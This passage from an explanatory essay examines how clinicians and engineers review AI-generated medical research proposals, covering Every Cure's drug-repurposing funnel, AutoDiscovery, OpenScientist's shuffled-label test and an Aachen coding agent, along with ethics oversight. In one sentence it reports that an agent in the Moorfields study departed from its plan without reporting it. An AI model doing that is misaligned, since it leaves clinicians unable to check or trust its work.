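The weight given to a reviewer's disagreement should therefore depend on its basis. If a clinician disputes the system's general medical knowledge, the diagnostic results are a good reason to check the literature before rejecting the proposal. If the clinician or engineer reports something about these patients or data that the system never saw, the system's diagnostic record is no reason to discount the objection.

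## Review programmes in use: their workload, membership and authority

Physicians at Every Cure, a US charity that looks for new uses for existing medicines, review more than 1,000 proposed uses a month. The charity's software scores every drug against every disease, whereas most systems described so far answer one researcher's question at a time. Every Cure has published how many proposed uses pass each stage of review.

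### From a knowledge graph to a physician

The process starts with a knowledge graph, a map of biomedical facts in which each drug, disease, gene or protein is a point and each known relationship is a line. David Fajgenbaum, the physician who co-founded the charity, gave an example in an interview with Marrs-Riggs and Roche (2025, *Every Cure*). People with Castleman disease, an immune disorder, have high levels of the protein interleukin-6, so a line joins the disease to the protein.

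The engineers turn each point into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and its connections. They then train models on drugs already known to treat particular diseases, according to Every Cure's technical documentation. The trained model gives each drug–disease pair a "treat score". A full run takes about 17 hours, down from roughly 100 days when the charity began.

In the notes to its public data, Every Cure warns that the scores indicate "biological plausibility, not repurposing potential". A drug can score highly for a disease that already has a better treatment. The physicians therefore assess whether the drug is likely to work, how much it would help patients and whether the project is feasible.

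The best ideas go to a Scientific Advisory Council of physicians, researchers and former regulators. According to Every Cure's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), ideas with limited evidence need laboratory work and those with more evidence need clinical trials. Some drugs already have good evidence but few doctors use them, and the charity tries to make these better known.

The physicians record their feedback as structured data, which the engineers use to retrain the ranking, so one clinician's judgement can affect thousands of later proposals. But the engineer and the clinician don't work through the same proposal together, so this isn't co-reasoning. Every Cure's AI experts sit on a separate Technical Advisory Council, which guides the software, while the Scientific Advisory Council endorses the drugs. Some members of the technical council have medical degrees, but in the earlier kidney example,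 a physician could still pass the drug without learning that the "stable kidneys" label came from creatinine.

Retraining can also spread a mistake. If a physician rejects a drug because there are too few patients for a trial, but the record contains only the rejection, the model may treat it as evidence against the drug's biology and lower the scores of similar drugs for common diseases. Physicians would then be less likely to see the proposals that could have exposed the error. Recording the reason for each rejection, and training only on rejections made for biological reasons, would reduce this risk.

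### Sixty million pairs or 75 million

Every Cure's published totals for drug–disease pairs differ because they depend on how many drugs and diseases are counted. Fajgenbaum's figures of about 4,000 drugs and 18,000 diseases give 72 million pairs. With the 18,500 diseases that Every Cure cites elsewhere, the total is 74 million, which the charity rounds to 75 million. Every Cure's *Matrix Project*, the guide to its software, gives about 60 million without a breakdown, but 3,500 drugs and 17,000 diseases would produce that total. An older total of 36 million in MIT Solve's *Every Cure* came from 3,000 drugs and 12,000 diseases.

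The larger number doesn't mean that the software has produced more ideas. With 4,000 drugs on the list, dividing one disease into three subtypes adds 8,000 drug–disease pairs.

The lists also act as a first filter. Every Cure's *Unlocking Cures for Those Who Need Them Most* limits the search to FDA-approved generic drugs that are still manufactured, and to severe diseases that lack good treatment. Those rules would have excluded both KIRA6 and cerivastatin.

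### How much the ranking rejects

If each review took 30 minutes, reading all 75 million pairs would take 37.5 million hours, or about 21,000 years of full-time work for one person. The top 0.01% is 7,500 pairs, which would take 3,750 hours, or about two working years. If a clinician and an engineer reviewed these pairs together, the total working hours would double.

Every Cure's physicians have in fact assessed about that many. The annual report gives these figures:

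| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Possible drug–disease pairs | 75 million | |
| Assessed | About 8,000 | 0.01% |
| Medical review | 99 | 1.2% |
| Deep-dive review | 16 | 16% |
| Endorsed by the Scientific Advisory Council | 11 | 69% |
| Active programme | 9 | 82% |

The ranking eliminates about 99.99% of pairs, and physicians judge only the rest. The lower rows are harder to interpret because some ideas came from patients, doctors and researchers instead of the software, and some of those that haven't advanced may still be waiting to be considered.

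A team can check a reviewer's rejections by testing a sample of them, but sampling would not work for the pairs that the ranking leaves unread. If 100 useful treatments were among those pairs, a physician who read 10,000 at random would have only about a 1% chance of finding one. A better method is to hide some known treatments from the model during training and see how highly it ranks them. Every Cure lists such tests among its methods. If only half of the hidden treatments reached the top 0.01%, the ranking would probably be missing at least half of the undiscovered ones too.

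The true loss could be larger, because the literature contains many more traces of an established treatment than of an undiscovered one. A stricter test would train the model only on facts published before a certain date and check whether it proposes treatments that doctors discovered later. An engineer would have to make sure that no later facts leaked into the training data, and a clinician would have to decide which of the later treatments work. In one 40-hour week, a pair could read 80 proposals or run part of this test, and the test might well prevent more errors.

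Review programmes publish totals much more often than reasons for rejection. Every Cure, for example, gives no reasons with its figures. Cures Within Reach, another US charity, pays for trials of repurposed drugs. It reports that it funded 16% of submissions in 2025, with help from 146 volunteer reviewers (Cures Within Reach, 2026). That figure covers all submissions, not only AI proposals, and a charity can turn down a sound trial for lack of money. In February 2026, the charity also announced three trials that it had selected specifically to test AI predictions.

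Software may soon make more of these decisions. Penn Medicine's *Drug Repurposing Impact Project* has built an automated score for how much good a repurposed drug could do, partly to help Every Cure choose among candidates. If programmes recorded a short code for each rejection, such as "unsafe", "already tested" or "data cannot support the claim", it would be clear which kinds of expert were stopping proposals. Without such records, nobody can tell from these programmes whether an engineer would have added much.

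### AutoDiscovery and one oncologist's notes

In August 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) announced that Providence Swedish Cancer Institute in Seattle would use its AutoDiscovery system in active cancer research. A user gives AutoDiscovery a dataset but no research question. Its agents propose hypotheses, write and run analysis code, and look for surprising results.

The system measures surprise by asking a language model, many times over, whether a hypothesis is true. Each answer counts from 0 for "definitely false" to 1 for "definitely true". It repeats the questions once the results are in:

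surprise = average answer after the analysis − average answer before it

If the average rises from 0.35 to 0.75, the surprise is 0.40. The system then concentrates on the most surprising lines of inquiry.

But a result that surprises a language model may have been known to oncologists for years, or may come from a coding error. Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) acknowledges that some of the system's statistically surprising hypotheses made little biological or clinical sense until experts supplied context.

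The evidence comes from *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, by Majumder, Linak and colleagues. They gave AutoDiscovery data on 1,097 people with breast cancer from a heavily studied public collection. Its first run tested 100 hypotheses at about $0.19 each. After the analysis, 27 seemed more likely than before, but the team judged none clinically useful. An oncologist then spent about four hours writing notes on 26 of the 27 (the other was a duplicate). The longest was 47 words.

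With these notes, the system tested 500 more hypotheses. The third most surprising positive result concerned invasive lobular carcinoma, which accounts for about 15% of US breast cancers, according to GeekWire's *AI turns up a promising finding in cancer data*. In these tumours, two genes that help restrain immune attacks were more active than in ductal carcinoma, the more common type. Some immunotherapy drugs work by lifting that restraint, but several trials of these drugs have excluded patients with lobular cancer.

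The improvement may have come from the notes, as Majumder and colleagues conclude, or from the size of the second run, which was five times as large. If one hypothesis in 500 were useful whether or not the system had notes, a run of 100 would still contain no useful hypotheses 82% of the time. The share of positive results fell from 27% to 22%. Running another 500 hypotheses without notes would cost about $95, and oncologists could then judge both sets without knowing which was which.

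The follow-up tests support part of the finding. In a separate collection of 770 tumours, both genes were slightly more active in lobular cancer, with median scores of 5.54 against 5.48 for one and 5.51 against 5.45 for the other. The team also found more of the relevant immune cells in 12 lobular tumours than in healthy breast tissue. But the original claim was that lobular tumours have more of these cells than ductal tumours, and a comparison with healthy tissue can't show that. A statistician or an oncologist could have asked for ductal samples before the experiment began.

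A clinician might also have asked how new the idea was, since Majumder and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same public collection that supported it. None of this undermines their practical suggestion to stop leaving lobular cancer out of immunotherapy trials, which could be right even if lobular and ductal tumours turned out to be equally responsive.

### OpenScientist on shuffled data

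Experts in each field evaluated OpenScientist's work for Roberts and colleagues and found technical and scientific faults. In one case study, the system compared brain cells that contained tangles of the protein tau with cells that did not. An expert recalculated the differences in gene activity and got almost the same numbers. However, the cells came from only eight donors, and the statistical method didn't account for similarities between cells from the same donor. The system also included in its explanation a gene whose activity differed by only about 1%.

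In a study of blood proteins and survival, the experts considered the prediction model good but the biological explanation overconfident. These evaluations can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because Roberts and colleagues had usable runs with data on 29 topics but presented seven, which they chose mainly because the users were engaged and an expert had finished the evaluation.

One of the researchers' tests didn't depend on an expert's opinion. OpenScientist had proposed four hypotheses about how multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, develops from earlier stages. The researchers gave it two versions of a new dataset of 162 samples, one with the disease-stage labels randomly shuffled. Any patterns linked to stage in the shuffled version were due to chance, so a reliable system should have found almost none.

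Across all comparisons between stages, the system reported 6,653 differences in gene activity in the real data but only 582 in the shuffled data. According to the paper's results section, the shuffled data supported none of the three hypotheses that the real data had supported. But according to the discussion section, some hypotheses remained statistically supported after shuffling.

The 582 differences in the shuffled data are themselves a warning, because the system corrected for testing many genes at once, and a proper correction should usually leave few differences or none. The cause could be an unlucky shuffle, since genes tend to vary together and false findings therefore come in batches, or it could be a fault in the analysis. Shuffling the labels 100 times would help to show which.

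OpenScientist reported that the signal in the shuffled data was weak, which Roberts and colleagues count in its favour. But it suggested that data processing might have hidden the signal and recommended another method of analysis to recover it, when there was no signal to recover. A researcher who took this advice might have kept trying methods until one produced a result. An engineer would more usefully have asked whether the labels were right.

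The test also casts doubt on a finding that Roberts and colleagues call a genuine biological insight. The system rejected its own hypothesis that the decisive change occurs between the first and second precursor stages, because the step from normal cells to the first stage involved more genes. The shuffled data showed the same pattern, which the paper treats as replication. But a pattern that also appears in shuffled data can't be evidence about the disease. The earlier step had 2.3 times as many differences as the later one in the real data and 4.1 times as many in the shuffled data. Shuffling doesn't change the number of samples at each stage, and differences are easier to detect between larger groups, so group size may explain the pattern.

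An OpenScientist run typically costs less than $10, so a team could require a shuffled-label test before asking anyone to review a finding from labelled data. The test would not answer the clinician's main question, which is whether a real pattern is of any use to patients.

### Replacing the engineer with a coding agent

*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, an April 2026 paper from University Hospital Aachen, proposes that clinicians direct a coding agent instead of working with an engineer. It argues that even long discussions between clinicians and engineers can produce a model that serves the wrong purpose, whereas an agent has some knowledge of both fields. Unlike a simulated clinician–engineer pair, this arrangement has a real clinician set the goal and decide which trade-offs are acceptable.

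The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, turned a request in ordinary language into a defined task and wrote a first version of the model. It then had up to 30 attempts to improve the code. After each change, it trained the model for 40 minutes and kept the change only if results on the validation images improved. The researchers withheld the test images until the end, a precaution that some developers of COVID-19 models had not taken.

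The agent did well on tasks that would normally need an engineer. In a task to tell melanoma from harmless moles, the share of melanomas caught rose from 60% to 91%, with the false-alarm rate held at 20%. In another task, only 425 of 8,062 training X-rays had the location of a wrist fracture marked. The agent discovered this without being told and used an early model to mark likely fractures on other images, and the share of fractures found rose from 51% to 72%.

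AI systems can also find errors that engineers have missed. At the Ai2 event, the journal editor Abraham Flaxman described a researcher who used an AI system to test algorithms from his own published papers. The system flagged an error in one of them, and after checking, the researcher asked the journal to retract the paper.

The Aachen study compared the agent's final models only with the agent's first versions. No human engineers, or clinicians working with engineers, did the same tasks for comparison. The results show that the agent can improve its own work, but not that it can do the job of the person it is meant to replace.

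In the melanoma request, the clinician asked the agent to try its best not to miss a single case, but at the false-alarm rate above, the model missed about one in 11. A model can miss almost no cases only by flagging a great many harmless moles. An engineer would probably have asked how many unnecessary biopsies the clinician would accept, and without one that question might go unasked. The Aachen system lets a clinician negotiate such trade-offs, but an inexperienced user may not know they exist.

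A clinician working alone with an agent would also have nobody to point out that the request itself is wrong. The Aachen design deliberately leaves the definition of success to the clinician. If someone had asked such an agent to predict the cost of care as a measure of illness, it might have built an accurate model with the same racial bias as the real one. The diagnostic experiments found that some language models also adopt a mistaken view when a clinician argues for it.

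The agent also checks its own work. In the Moorfields study, an agent departed from its plan without reporting it, and a clinician who doesn't read code could not have noticed. In the Aachen experiment on chest drains, researchers measured the improvement using labels from another model built with the same system. That model was very accurate in its own tests, so this probably made little difference, but it removed one independent check.

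*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* warns that its agent may do much worse when a solution depends on undocumented practices at a particular hospital. It suggests that such agents may be most valuable for reducing the work of translation, not for replacing specialists. As a compromise, the clinician and the agent could build the model, and an engineer who had no part in building it could spend a day examining the code and data. This would keep most of the time saved and restore the independent check.

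### Who is missing from a pair

Some programmes have a clinical review with no engineer, and others bring in several professions. In *Bridging the Computational-Experimental Gap*, a language model sorted 2,330 research abstracts on 90 possible Alzheimer's drugs in 71 minutes, and two clinicians then independently scored the shortlist. *Human and Machine Intelligence Together Drive Drug Repurposing in Rare Diseases* describes a Vanderbilt University team that combines scientific, clinical and legal experts, and in which people decide whether to proceed.

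A clinician–engineer pair perhaps most obviously lacks a statistician. An engineer can correctly code a statistical test that is wrong for the data. The Moorfields analysis treated two eyes from one patient as independent, and OpenScientist made much the same mistake with brain cells from one donor.

The main doubt about ripasudil was whether a tolerable dose can reach the diseased tissue. A pharmacologist would know this, whereas a practising clinician knows the usual doses of familiar drugs but may not know how an eye drop spreads through the eye. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* lists poor pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs, distributes and removes a drug) among the common reasons that drug candidates fail, along with lack of efficacy and harm.

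Trial specialists can judge whether enough suitable patients exist and whether the planned outcome would change treatment. They might have noticed that the case for binimetinib described two different groups of patients.

Patients know which improvements matter to them and which side effects they would tolerate. Every Cure's medical team works with patient organisations when it assesses an idea, and the charity's Scientific Advisory Council includes pharmacy experts. In some respects, then, its review involves a broader group than a clinician–engineer pair.

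Giving all these people a veto would block many sound proposals. At the false-rejection rate in the earlier worked example, a group of six would pass only 53% of them, compared with 81% for a pair. It would be better for the pair to ask other experts specific questions, such as whether a drug reaches the retina, and to seek a patient's view before anyone decides which outcome a trial will measure.

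### Who has to listen

An ethics committee can stop a study from starting, which a review pair usually can't. In the United States, federal rules require such a committee to approve most research on people before it begins. The committee checks that the risks are reasonable relative to the expected benefits, that researchers have minimised those risks, and that participants give informed consent. If it refuses approval, the institution can't overrule it.

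This check happens only after someone has written a study plan, and it doesn't normally cover experiments on laboratory cell lines. Under US rules, committees also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as a risk of the research. A committee could therefore approve a harmless study of old eye photographs even if clinics might later rely on the resulting model for something it can't do. Committees must have members with and without a scientific background, but the rules don't require an engineer or a statistician.

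At Providence, an ethics board approved both the computer analysis and the tissue study of breast cancer. Approving a study doesn't mean judging every hypothesis in it, and AutoDiscovery later tested 600.

The January 2026 drug development principles from the European Medicines Agency and the FDA call for mixed expertise in more than ethics review. But the principles are guidance, and they don't require a company to record or answer experts' objections, so a company could consult both kinds of expert, ignore them, and still claim to have followed the wording.

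In practice, a reviewer's objection is binding only if the organisation's rules or its funder make it so. Every Cure draws up detailed plans for a drug after its Scientific Advisory Council has endorsed it, so the council appears to control entry to the programme. The US health research agency ARPA-H funds the work and, according to ARPA-H's *MATRIX*, expects at least 30 of the best candidates to go on to laboratory or clinical testing. That target could pressure reviewers to approve enough candidates to meet it, though 30 is a tiny fraction of those available.

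Some proposals can reach patients without going through an ethics committee, because doctors in the US may prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use and ordinary prescribing isn't research. Fajgenbaum told Marrs-Riggs and Roche that prescriptions for leucovorin tripled after a CBS story about its use in children with delayed speech and a folate deficiency in the brain. Each doctor still had to decide whether to prescribe it. But when a charity promotes an existing drug directly to doctors and families, the charity's own review may be the last organised check.

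An organisation could give a clinician–engineer pair some influence without giving it a veto. It could require the research team to answer each of the pair's objections in writing before spending any money, and to attach the exchange to later applications to funders and ethics committees. The team could still go ahead, but the funders and committees with the power to stop it would know what the pair had found.
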